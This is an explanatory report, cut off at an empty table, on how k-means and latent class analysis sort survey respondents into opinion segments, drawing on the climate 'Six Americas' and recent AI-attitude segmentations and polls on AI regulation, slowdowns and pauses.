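In cluster analysis, the researcher lets a computer look for groups of people whose answers are close together. In the common version, called k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the computer tries to minimise

total = Σ (distance between each person and the centre of that person's group)²

where the centre is the group's average answer to every question. The computer starts with k trial centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. Different trial centres can lead to different groups, so researchers run the procedure many times and keep the result with the smallest total.

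The groups also depend on the units of measurement. Take three invented respondents.

| | Worry about AI (1 to 4) | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 10% |
| Ben | 1 | 12% |
| Carla | 4 | 40% |

If the chances are entered as percentages (10, 12 and 40), the squared distance from Ana to Ben is 3² + 2² = 13, and the squared distance from Ana to Carla is 30² = 900. With two groups, k-means puts Ana with Ben. If the chances are entered as 0.10, 0.12 and 0.40, the squared distances are about 9 and 0.09, and Ana joins Carla. To keep the units from affecting the groups, researchers usually rescale every question to have the same spread. Rescaling is still a choice about how much each question counts. It gives a badly worded question as much influence as a good one, and five questions about jobs will outweigh one about extinction.

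The researcher can't choose k by picking the smallest total, because the total generally falls as k grows and reaches zero when every person is a separate group. Researchers commonly stop adding groups when another one reduces the total only slightly, but this can find groups that don't exist. For example, if opinion is spread evenly from 0 to 100, splitting people at 50 still reduces the total by three quarters.

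### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis is a statistical model that explains patterns of answers by membership in a few unobserved groups, called classes. Each class has its own probability of giving each answer. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, give the formula, which in words is

P(answers) = Σ share of class × Π probability of each answer in that class

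The symbol Π means that the probabilities for all the questions are multiplied, and Σ means that the results for all the classes are added. Multiplying is correct only if the answers are unrelated within a class. This assumption, called local independence, means that class membership explains all of the connection between answers.

Suppose the public consists of two classes, with these probabilities of answering "yes".

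| | Class A (40% of people) | Class B (60% of people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI worry you? | 0.9 | 0.2 | 48% |
| Should the law require safety tests? | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50% |
| Should the government spend more on AI safety? | 0.7 | 0.4 | 52% |

Among all respondents, 32% say yes to both of the first two questions, but only 24% would if the answers were unrelated. The model uses this kind of excess to detect the classes. The classes aren't visible in the last column, where the public seems evenly divided on every question.

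The model can also estimate the probability that a person belongs to each class. For example, someone might answer yes, yes and no. The probability of being in class A and giving these answers is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0864. For class B it is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0216. The two add up to 0.108, so this person belongs to class A with probability 0.0864 / 0.108, or 0.80.

In a real survey, nobody knows the shares and probabilities in advance. The computer starts with guesses, calculates how likely each person is to belong to each class, uses the results to improve the guesses, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Three yes-or-no questions are barely enough for two classes. They give eight possible patterns of answers, but the percentages of people giving each pattern must add up to 100, so only seven of them can vary freely. The model has seven numbers to estimate, which leaves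 no information to test whether it is right.

If the researcher puts everyone in their most likely class, 13% of people in this example will be in the wrong one. The class sizes are still almost right, with 41% in class A instead of 40%, because most of the errors cancel out. But each class now contains some people who belong in the other, so the two look more alike than they are. Rafe and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this before comparing their classes.

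### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class nearly always improves the fit, so researchers use measures that penalise complexity. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = –2 × log-likelihood + p × ln(n)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits, p is the number of quantities it estimates, and n is the number of people. Lower values are better.

Rafe and colleagues sorted respondents into classes using nine questions about AI that Pew asked 5,255 Americans in August 2024. Each additional class added 31 quantities to estimate, which raised the BIC's penalty by about 266 points. Even so, the BIC fell by 1,128 points from three classes to four, by 687 from four to five, and by 102 from six to seven. It never reached a minimum, so it couldn't be used alone to choose the number of classes.

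Rafe and colleagues also checked how clearly the model assigned people to classes. The usual measure is entropy, which is 1 when every assignment is certain, and researchers conventionally want at least 0.8. Models with up to five classes met that threshold. But one class in the five-class model contained only 1.5% of respondents, below their 5% minimum, so they chose four classes.

A researcher can also test the classes by rerunning the model from many random starting points, leaving out one question at a time, or fitting the model separately to Republicans and Democrats. Replicating the classes in a new sample is more convincing, because the other checks reuse the same respondents.

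None of these tests shows that the public consists of separate groups. Suppose people differ only in how worried they are, on a smooth scale from calm to terrified. More worried people will say yes to more of the questions, so the answers will be correlated. A model that can represent this correlation only with classes will cut the scale into slices, and a larger sample will often support more slices. The slices will also replicate well, because the same scale is present in every sample.

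If class A scores higher than class B on every question, and B scores higher than C, the classes may be slices of one scale. But if B is the most worried about jobs and the least worried about extinction, a single scale can't explain the pattern. Researchers can also fit a model with a continuous scale and check whether the classes fit any better. Slices can still be useful, as income brackets are, as long as nobody mistakes the boundaries for gaps between kinds of people.

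### The Six Americas of climate opinion

The best-known segmentation of public opinion on a risk is Global Warming's Six Americas, which comes from the Yale and George Mason climate surveys. *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2011) describes the original analysis. The researchers surveyed 2,164 Americans in the autumn of 2008, splitting the questionnaire into two sessions because of its length. They then sorted respondents into groups by running a latent class analysis on 36 of the questions, which covered beliefs about warming, involvement in the issue, behaviour and preferred responses.

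| Segment | Share in 2008 | Say humans cause warming | Thought given to the issue (1 to 4) | Support for a treaty to cut emissions by 90% (1 to 4) | Support for renewable energy research (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18% | 88% | 3.65 | 3.51 | 3.84 |
| Concerned | 33% | 79% | 2.75 | 3.07 | 3.57 |
| Cautious | 19% | 49% | 2.22 | 2.64 | 3.31 |
| Disengaged | 12% | 39% | 1.71 | 2.68 | 3.16 |
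| Doubtful | 11% | 8% | 2.19 | 1.98 | 3.14 |
| Dismissive | 7% | 1% | 2.82 | 1.49 | 2.96 |

Average support for the treaty was about 2.8, a seemingly mild approval that combined strong support among the Alarmed with strong opposition among the Dismissive. Every segment, by contrast, supported research on renewable energy. A legislator who wants a policy that would survive a change of government could learn more from the table than from the two averages.

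One scale isn't enough to describe how the segments differ. Belief in human causes falls steadily from the Alarmed to the Dismissive, but the Dismissive have thought about the issue more than any segment except the Alarmed. Two scales might be enough, one for how far people accept the problem and another for how involved they are in it.

The choice of six segments was partly a matter of convenience. Maibach and colleagues tried only five, six and seven segments, to keep the result practical. Seven fitted slightly better, but they found six easier to interpret. They ran each model from 5,000 random starting points and got the same solution repeatedly, so the computer had probably found the best six segments, but this doesn't show that there are six kinds of American. Morrison, Parton and Hine (2018), in *Increasing belief but issue fatigue*, also chose six segments for Australia, although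 models with more segments fitted better. They cite another Australian study that used a broader set of questions and found five.

To test whether the segments were useful, Maibach and colleagues used them to predict support for nine specific policies. Segment membership explained 41% of the variation, political ideology explained 12%, and demographic traits such as age and income explained about 1%. The comparison somewhat favors the segments, because some of the 36 questions used to define them asked how much effort the country should make against warming and how high a priority it should be, so the segments partly measured policy support already.

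The segments are also of little use for predicting people's attitudes on other subjects. *Comparative analysis of Australian climate change and COVID-19 vaccine audience segments* reports that climate sceptics can be vaccine enthusiasts. A researcher who wants segments for AI has to build them from questions about AI.

### The four-question version

Few surveys have room for 36 questions on one subject. Maibach and colleagues also produced a 15-question version, which put 84% of the original respondents in the right segment. *Six Americas short survey* (Chryst, Marlon and colleagues, 2018) reduced the set to four questions: how worried people are about global warming, how much they think it will harm them personally, how much they think it will harm future generations, and how important the issue is to them.

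The researchers used 11 national surveys from 2008 to 2015 and set aside a fifth of the respondents for testing. They used a machine-learning method on the rest to rank the 15 questions by how well each predicted a person's segment. They then added questions to a simpler model in that order until it correctly placed about 70% of the people in every segment. Among the test respondents, accuracy ranged from 70% for the Doubtful to 87% for the Dismissive. Most mistakes placed people in a neighbouring segment. For instance, 26% of the Alarmed were classified as Concerned.

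Chryst and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 0.91, which implies that about 73% of people were placed in the right segment. The average is higher because accuracy is measured separately for each of the six segments, and a person placed in the wrong one counts as an error for only two segments and as correct for the other four.

The short form is less reliable for individuals. When 241 people answered it twice, two to three weeks apart, the correlation between their two segments was 0.66, and only 59% of those classified as Concerned the first time were classified that way again. So many people are unlikely to have changed their minds about the climate in under a month. Researchers can use the short form to estimate the size of a segment, but shouldn't rely too much on one person's label.

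### How the shares have moved

By mid-2010 the Alarmed had shrunk from 18% to about 13%, and concern also fell in the questions about worry over the same period. Between two surveys conducted within a month of each other that year, each segment's size differed by at most three percentage points, so the method gives consistent results when opinion has had little time to change.

*Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal) reports that the Alarmed grew from 15% in 2014 to 26% in 2024, while the Cautious fell from 23% to 18%. If each wave had 1,000 people and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on these changes would be a little over 4 points, so the Alarmed clearly grew and the Cautious probably shrank.

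The Alarmed and the Concerned together grew only from 47% to 54%, so the Concerned must have shrunk from 32% to 28%. The surveys are repeated cross-sections and can't show who changed groups, but a natural explanation is that some Concerned people became Alarmed and some Cautious people became Concerned.

How much a segment appears to grow also depends on which years are compared. Internet Brothers' *new polling on climate change denial is out alarm is in* (2020), a blog post, gives 11% for the Alarmed in 2015 and 26% in 2020. The segment therefore more than doubled in those five years, but it was no larger in 2024 than in 2020. It may still have changed between 2020 and 2024, because worry about warming peaked during those years.

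### Fixed definitions or new ones

These trends are meaningful only because the researchers applied the 2008 classes to every later survey, so "Alarmed" meant the same pattern of answers each time. They could instead have run a new analysis on each wave, which can reveal new groups but can also make opinions appear to change when they haven't.

Suppose people score 0, 50 or 100 on a scale of worry about AI, and a researcher uses k-means to find two groups in each wave of the survey.

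| | Score 0 | Score 50 | Score 100 | Size of the more worried group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 29% | 40% | 31% | 31% |
| Wave 2 | 31% | 40% | 29% | 69% |

In both waves, the total is smallest when the middle 40% are put with the smaller of the two outer groups, which is the calm group in wave 1 and the worried group in wave 2. The researcher would report that the worried group had more than doubled, even though the share with the highest score had fallen by two points, a drop that could easily be chance. If the centres from wave 1 were kept, the worried group would go from 31% to 29%.

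Running a new analysis can also hide a real change. Suppose opinion is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone becomes 10 points more worried. A new analysis with two groups will divide the public at 60 instead of 50, so each group will still contain half the public. With the old dividing line, the worried group would have grown from 50% to 60%.

Even when the group definitions stay the same, changing the questions used to sort people can change the size of the groups. In the 2008 survey, the latent class model classified 12.2% of people as Disengaged and 10.6% as Doubtful, while the 15-question version classified 14.9% and 8.0% of the same people that way. The Yale and George Mason researchers used the 15 questions in October 2015 and November 2016 but all 36 in March 2016, so small changes between those waves may come from the questionnaire. The interview method can also affect the results.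 Chryst and colleagues note that people are less likely to say "don't know" on the telephone, and that answer is an important sign that someone belongs among the Disengaged.

Fixed definitions also prevent new segments from appearing. If a large group of people came to accept that warming is dangerous but gave up on stopping it, the 2008 definitions would spread them across the old segments. Morrison and colleagues compromised in their Australian surveys of 2011 and 2016 by running one latent class analysis on respondents from both years, which produced a single set of segments that reflected both waves. The Doubtful and Dismissive together fell from 28% to 20%, and the Cautious and Disengaged rose from 27% to 33%. But each new wave changes the combined sample, so the researcher has to recalculate the old shares.

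### Do the questions still mean the same thing?

A segment can keep its name while its members change so much that it is unclear in what sense it is still the same segment. Between 2011 and 2016, the average age of Australia's Disengaged segment fell from 48 to 40, and the share who thought humans cause climate change rose from 18% to 41%. The share who wanted Australia to cut emissions whatever other countries did fell from 40% to 20%. Morrison and colleagues suggest that former Doubtful and Dismissive people had joined the segment and kept some of their old views.

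The meaning of a question can also change between surveys. The Australian surveys asked how often people turned down the heating in winter. The 2011 survey took place in winter (August) and the 2016 survey in summer (January and February). Average scores fell by 19%, and Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that the season may be part of the reason. In an AI survey, a question about daily chatbot use would have a similar problem. In 2023 a daily user was probably an enthusiast, but daily use is common now. A segment of "enthusiasts" based on this question could grow just because chatbot use had spread.

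Researchers can test for this by fitting two models to all the waves together. Both let the size of each class change between waves, but only the second also lets the probability that class members give each answer change. If the second model fits much better even after the penalty for complexity, at least one question no longer relates to the classes in the same way. Researchers can then find that question and either drop it or let only its probabilities change.

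Even with perfect questions, averages within a segment can mislead. Suppose four people have worry scores of 3, 4, 5 and 8, and anyone with at least 5 counts as Concerned. The Concerned segment averages 6.5. If everyone's score rises by one point, the person who had 4 joins the segment, and its average rises only to 6.7 because the newcomer's score of 5 pulls it down.

### Following people between groups

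With a panel, researchers can study who moves from one segment to another. If they classify people separately in each wave and count how many changed, they also count classification errors as movement. In the earlier example with invented classes A and B, if nobody ever changed class but each person's answers varied at random within it, about 23% of people would still be assigned to a different class the second time.

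Latent transition analysis is meant to separate real movement from this kind of error. It extends the latent class model to two waves:

P(both sets of answers) = Σ share of first class × P(moving to second class) × P(first answers in first class) × P(second answers in second class)

The sum covers every pair of classes, including pairs where the person stays in the same class. Because each wave has several questions, the model can estimate how unreliable the answers are from how they relate to each other within a wave. Two waves can therefore be enough, whereas a model with only one question per wave needs three. The model assumes that people don't repeat their earlier answers for reasons unrelated to their class, such as remembering what they said. If they do, it will tend to underestimate how many people changed class.

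Without such a model, researchers can roughly estimate classification error from the share of people who move in the unexpected direction. Morrison and colleagues describe a study of American high school students who watched a 50-minute presentation on climate science. Researchers classified the students into the Six Americas a few days before the presentation and again a few days after. Afterwards, 38% were in a more engaged segment than before and 13% were in a less engaged one. The presentation is unlikely to have made many students less engaged, so most of the 13% were probably classification errors. If errors toward more engaged segments were about as common, roughly a third of the apparent gains were errors too.

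## Which groups have surveys found in public opinion on AI?

Several teams have sorted the public into groups based on views about AI. Each team asked different questions, and their results differ on the number and size of the groups.

### The groups and the questions behind them

In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) applied latent class analysis to a nationally representative survey of 2,700 Americans. They sorted people only by the risks and benefits each person saw in AI, and found five groups. The negative group sees more risk than benefit, the ambivalent group sees a lot of both, and the tepid group sees slightly more benefit than risk. The ambiguous group sees a moderate amount of both, and the indifferent group sees little of either. The survey dates from 2020, so these groups describe opinion before ChatGPT.

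Rafe and colleagues found the four classes in Pew's 2024 data using answers to nine questions. Six asked how concerned people were about particular harms, such as job losses, impersonation and the misuse of personal information. The other three asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone too far or not far enough.

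| Class | Share | Usual answer about the six harms | Distrust AI with important decisions | Regulation has not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No usual answer | – | Evenly divided |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" | 46% | 44% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" | 68% | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" | 79% | 67% |

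Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans don't simply range from low to high concern, but three of their four classes correspond to neighbouring answers on one scale, as they would if people did range that way. Some people also tend to pick the end of any scale, so the division between "very" and "extremely" may partly reflect how people answer rather than how concerned they are. Consistent with this, answers within a class were still related for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, although the model assumes they are unrelated.

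One result counts against placing the classes on a single scale. Moderate Skeptics rated AI's driving, compared with human driving, lower than any other class did, including the two that worry more. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to distrust, but that can't be the whole explanation, since those two classes also distrust AI more than Moderate Skeptics do.

Diffusion's *California AI Compass* is based on an online survey of 1,400 Californian adults in spring 2025, with extra Black, Asian American and technology-savvy respondents. The analysts took questions about values, worldviews, perceived risks and feelings about AI, and used factor analysis to find those whose answers went together. They then ran k-means clustering on the most representative questions, which grouped respondents into five "mindsets". The last two columns show how many people in each mindset want strong laws to make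 AI safe and how many would trust companies to innovate responsibly.

| Mindset | Share | More excited about AI's future | More concerned | Want strong laws | Trust companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 72% | 18% | 48% | 37% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 68% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | – | 63% | 69% | 17% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 12% | 75% | 81% | 9% |
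| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 2% | 96% | 82% | 6% |

In every mindset, even among the Market Optimists, more people favor strong laws than favor trusting companies. The mindsets therefore differ mostly in the size of the majority for regulation.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had the narrower aim of finding people whom campaigners could mobilise about AI risks. They surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents placed themselves on 15 sliders between opposite statements. The researchers condensed the answers into uncorrelated scales and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which is similar to latent class analysis but works with continuous scores. The Bayesian information criterion favoured 20 segments. The researchers picked out five whose members were likely to take civic action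 and were either worried about some aspect of AI or thought their jobs were exposed to it. The paper concentrates on two of these.

Tech-Positive Urbanites are well educated and use AI a lot, but are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. World Guardians are somewhat older and richer, and worry more about future generations than about their own jobs. 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share in any segment. The researchers estimate that there are 20.2 million Tech-Positive Urbanites and 31.2 million World Guardians, or roughly 4% and 7% of adults in the five countries.

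The paper calls these segments particularly receptive to messages about everyday harms from AI, but the evidence for this is indirect. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on a separate sample of 1,063 Americans, who found those about jobs and children the most compelling and those about extinction the least. The team broke down the results by demographic group rather than by segment, so it did not measure how Tech-Positive Urbanites or World Guardians reacted.

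Market researchers instead group people to find out who might buy or use a product. YouGov's *How do Americans actually feel about AI?* divides people into AI optimists (37%), AI abstainers (34%) and the "AI ignorant" (29%), based on research in 2023 and 2024 into their attitudes, understanding and use. The Harris Poll surveyed 16,017 adults in eight countries in January 2026 and found six groups, from "AI Maximizers" to "Disengaged Non-Users". Health Populi, a blog about health care, reports that 31% of the "Skeptical Resisters" would still be interested in health guidance from AI. That is more useful to a company that sells health apps than to a legislator, because people may avoid AI out of fear or because they have no use for it, and the two groups may want different laws.

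### Which groups recur

This table compares the three studies that grouped a whole population by its opinions. It matches similar groups across the studies, but the matches are approximate.

| | Bao and colleagues (2020 data) | Rafe and colleagues (2024 data) | Diffusion (2025, California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Risks and benefits | Mostly risks | Values, risks and feelings |
| Worried | Negative 33.3% | Concerned Pragmatists 42.8%, Extreme Alarm 29.1% | Alarmed Populists 19%, Pragmatic Skeptics 14% |
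| Hopeful | Tepid 24.0% | AI Ambivalent 10.6% | Hopeful Regulators 23%, Market Optimists 14% |
| In between | Ambivalent 28.5%, Ambiguous 7.5% | Moderate Skeptics 17.5% | None |
| Disengaged | Indifferent 6.6% | None | Cautiously Disengaged 30% |

Every study found a worried group and a more hopeful one, which is to be expected because some people in any survey about worry will worry more than others. The group sizes from different studies can't be combined into a trend. If they were, the table would show the worried share rising from 33% in 2020 to 72% in 2024 and falling back to 33% a year later, while Pew's fixed question shows no similar swing. The 72% is high because two thirds of the questions were about harms and the worried classes include everyone who was typically "very concerned".

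A survey can identify people who see both great risks and great benefits in AI only if it asks about both. Bao and colleagues did so and found that more than a quarter of Americans were ambivalent, meaning they saw both. Rafe and colleagues use the same word for a very different group, the class that worries least, trusts AI most and is most often excited about it. Comparing the two studies by their labels would therefore wrongly suggest that ambivalence had fallen by more than half.

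What surveys find about disengaged people depends even more on how the group is defined. Bao's indifferent group sees little risk in AI, while 63% of Diffusion's Cautiously Disengaged are concerned about AI's future. The Cautiously Disengaged also know little about AI and are unusually likely to be unsure.

Surveys that ask different questions find different groups. *The artificial intelligence divide* (Wang, Boerman and colleagues, 2025) included knowledge and skills in a latent class analysis of 1,088 Dutch people. It found both "expert advocates" and "expert skeptics", a distinction that none of the American studies could have made. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) grouped Swedes by which AI developments they expect. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that researchers have also grouped survey respondents by how they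 think AI will affect jobs and prices.

### Do the groups predict what people want from policy?

Daniel Stone, who runs Diffusion, argues that worldviews predict political behaviour far better than age, income or geography. In *Mapping California’s AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* (Stone, 2025), he also says that Californians' views of AI don't follow party lines neatly. If he is right, legislators should pay more attention to groups with shared worldviews than to the usual breakdowns by party and age.

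Some evidence suggests that demographics matter little. Rafe and colleagues tried to predict which class of opinion people fell into from age, sex, education, party, income and other traits, but their model fitted only slightly better than one with no traits (a pseudo-R² of 0.025). The University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) also gives attitudes and direct experience more weight than demographics.

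But the Californian survey itself found a large demographic gap among registered voters. College-educated men under 50 were more excited than concerned by 24 points, while women aged 50 and over without a degree were more concerned than excited by 61 points. The gap between the extreme mindsets is even larger, but the analysts built the mindsets from people's feelings about AI, so some gap was inevitable.

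Policy preferences are a better test, and Diffusion's published figures allow a rough one. The share of the variation in support for strong laws that the mindsets explain is

Σ share of mindset × (support in mindset – overall support)² / [overall support × (1 – overall support)]

With overall support at 70%, this comes to about 0.011 / 0.21, or 5% of the variation. A single question that split Californians in half would explain as much if support for strong laws differed by 21 percentage points between the halves. The Six Americas explained 41% of the variation in support for climate policies, although support for a whole set of policies is easier to predict than one yes-or-no answer.

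In the 2024 data, support for regulation is almost the same in the largest class (65%) and the most alarmed class (67%), so a legislator would learn little about a voter's support from knowing which of the two the voter belonged to. The data also can't fairly test whether class membership predicts support for regulation, because answers to the regulation question helped define the classes.

A single question about worry doesn't strongly predict people's views on regulation either. Rafe and colleagues found an association of only 0.14 between those views and whether people were more excited or concerned, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). None of the other seven questions had an association above 0.17.

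The best evidence for dividing the public into segments comes from comparing Market Optimists with Hopeful Regulators. Both groups are excited about AI, about two-thirds male, and more likely than other groups to work in technology, but support for strong laws is 22 points higher among Hopeful Regulators. A pollster who asked only about excitement would miss this difference. Asking about party might be enough to find it, though, because most Hopeful Regulators are Democrats and Market Optimists are the only group that leans Republican.

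Segments that leave out opinions on AI predict those opinions much less well. The preprint *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) sorted 40,960 people in 24 countries into 11 profiles based on their values and social position. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the profiles. Even if half of the people had been in the lowest profile and half in the highest, the profiles would have explained less than 2% of the variation in this opinion. The strongest predictor was a single question about whether science and technology make the world better or worse.

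Nobody seems to have published the direct comparison needed to test Stone's claim for AI. A researcher could build segments without any policy questions, then check in a new sample whether they improve predictions of policy support after accounting for party, age and one question about worry. Segments can't predict support better than the full set of answers used to build them, because they summarize those answers and lose detail, so their only possible advantage over the full set is convenience.

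### The case for segments and the case against

These studies are useful largely because they make it easier to choose whom to persuade. Stone writes that policymakers can't build a lasting consensus without knowing which groups already agree with them and which they could win over. Diffusion recommends concentrating on Pragmatic Skeptics and Alarmed Populists, who together make up a third of Californian adults, because they are worried and open to persuasion. Bao and colleagues have a more democratic purpose, suggesting that officials seek out people from segments with different levels of support for AI so that they hear a wider range of voices.

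Segments can also reveal opposite reactions that an average hides. Diffusion asked some respondents how important it is for America to advance AI, and others how important it is to do so "before China does". Mentioning China raised net importance by 15 points overall and by 41 among Alarmed Populists, but lowered it by 33 among Market Optimists. Probably only about 100 Market Optimists saw each version, so the margin of error on their change is roughly 25 points, but the fall is large enough to be believable. A campaign that relied on the average would annoy some of its supporters.

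The objection is that naming the clusters makes arbitrary divisions look like facts about people. Diffusion tried four, five and six clusters and chose five partly because they were easy to interpret and relevant to policy. The analysts were also looking for profiles such as "base support" and "strong opposition", so finding them is less impressive. With a different number of clusters, some people labelled Pragmatic Skeptics might have been labelled Alarmed Populists, and campaigners would have received different advice about how to talk to them.

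Flanders and Nungsari measured how much such choices matter. They rebuilt their 11 profiles three times with a different random starting point or technical setting, then compared the results with the originals. Agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.68 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Their method differed from that of the other studies, so this doesn't show that the Californian mindsets are equally unstable, but it is a good reason to ask for the same check on them.

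Two sources can even use the same name for a group but describe it so differently that a campaigner would treat it very differently depending on the source. According to Diffusion's report, the Cautiously Disengaged have the lowest civic engagement of any mindset, but Stone's article describes them as "civically engaged in general, yet disengaged on AI".

### Has anyone repeated a segmentation?

As of October 2026, no team appears to have defined groups in public opinion on AI and then published a second survey wave using the same definitions. This may be partly because researchers get more credit for finding new groups than for reusing old ones. Diffusion and the paper by Rafe and colleagues both describe their work as the first of its kind, and neither applied the groups that Bao and colleagues had already found.

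Some projects have compared groups across survey waves, but defined the groups by something other than views on AI. In Latin America, Cremaschi and colleagues compared four classes of respondents in each Latinobarómetro wave and found small but consistent differences in fear of AI. They built the classes from demographics, political attitudes, trust and economic outlook, and the wording of the fear question changed. The tables in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover two waves of about 1,300 Americans each, in February–March and June–July 2026, and break down both by how much people use AI. The membership of these groups will change as use spreads.

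*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) extended the Californian project to 2,911 British adults. Even with identical definitions, comparing the two places would not show how opinion changed over time. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) may be more useful for that. The university asked 2,519 Americans about AI's risks and benefits in October 2025 and compared the results with its 2022 report. If enough of the questions match those from 2020, researchers could apply Bao's five groups to the new answers.

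Developing a short-form measure, like the four-question version of the Six Americas, would first require a long survey. That survey should use a large probability sample and cover perceived risks, perceived benefits, trust, and how much people think about AI. It should leave out specific policies so researchers can later test whether the groups predict views on them. Researchers could then shorten and test the survey, as Chryst and colleagues did with the climate questions, and publish the scoring so any pollster could use it.

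A cheaper option is to sort people with two questions, one about how much harm they expect from AI and one about how much good. People who expect a lot of both would count as ambivalent, those who expect a lot of harm but not much good as worried, those who expect the reverse as hopeful, and those who expect little of either or don't know as disengaged. This would put Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators in the same group. A third question, on whether government usually solves problems or makes them worse, would probably separate many of them.

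Tracking small segments also requires large samples. With 1,000 people per wave and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on a change in the size of a 14% segment is about 3.7 points. For a change in what the segment's members want, the margin is about 14 points, because each wave includes only 140 of them. Reducing that margin to 6 points would take about 5,700 people per wave.

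## What regulation do people want, and does support survive a stated cost?

In all five Californian groups, more people favoured strong laws on AI than favoured trusting companies. But such laws might delay useful products or help a foreign competitor, and someone who favours a law in a survey may not want it once they consider these drawbacks. Pollsters can check with a trade-off question, which asks respondents to weigh a benefit against a stated drawback.

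Support for AI regulation is very high when survey questions don't mention a cost. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, in a July survey of 1,690 American adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. In a nationally representative survey that Gallup ran in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that works on American competitiveness in technology, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). A question with 97% agreement is nearly useless for tracking because the figure has almost no room to rise.

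### Trade-off questions

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between caution and speed, including Gallup in the same 2025 survey. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a similar question from the Axios Harris poll. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers interviews with 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025. Quinnipiac University asked two such questions in its national poll of adults released on 30 September 2026. *86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies*, from the Arabic-language outlet El Balad, reports the second.

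| Poll | Cautious option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Businesses should get AI right, even if progress is slower: 77% | Advance rapidly despite possible errors: 23% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means reducing those rules: 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the country: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
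| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI down: 86% | Oppose this: 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Put safety ahead of leading in innovation: 81% | – |

Support for regulation seems to stay high when people are told it could slow development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was important to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent standards even if they slowed development. The five-point gap doesn't measure the effect of mentioning slower development, because the two questions also describe different policies. To measure that effect, a pollster would need to run a split-ballot experiment, asking the same question with and without the "even if" clause.

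A bigger problem is that many people wouldn't see slower AI development as a drawback. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel, interviewed on 24–28 September. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Most of the public may therefore hear "even if it slows down AI development" as a second reason to say yes.

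Quinnipiac's figures still show that some people accept a real cost. In the same poll, 86% supported the independent standards and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. At least 9% of Americans therefore supported the standards without asking for a slowdown, or about two fifths of the remaining 23%.

Gallup's wording also makes caution easy to choose because it refers to maintaining rules, although the United States had no general federal law on AI safety in 2025. Some people who would keep a rule they assume already exists might hesitate to introduce a new one. The University of Maryland (2025) instead asked about five specific proposals before Congress. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals.

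### Slowing down or stopping

Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty percent wanted to stop work on powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted to slow down. According to El Balad, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster.

Support for stopping AI was lower in CBS News's YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026. Very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down. The two results are compatible, because Quinnipiac's option describes a halt that ends once someone has evaluated the systems, rather than a permanent stop. Summarizing Quinnipiac's result as "30% want to stop AI" would leave out this condition, which probably attracted many of those respondents.

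Support for a pause also depends on how the question describes the debate. In spring 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov tried three wordings and found 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a similar question that April, but mentioned only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one of YouGov's versions gave a number above 1,000. It also explained why other leaders disagreed. It found 51% in favour and 25% against, a lead of 26 points, compared with at least 35 in YouGov's results.

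### Forced choices between policies

A trade-off question can also ask people to choose between policies, as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) did. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran this survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June 2026, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. AIPI advocates a cautious approach to AI, as Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) noted when the group published its early polling.

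| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
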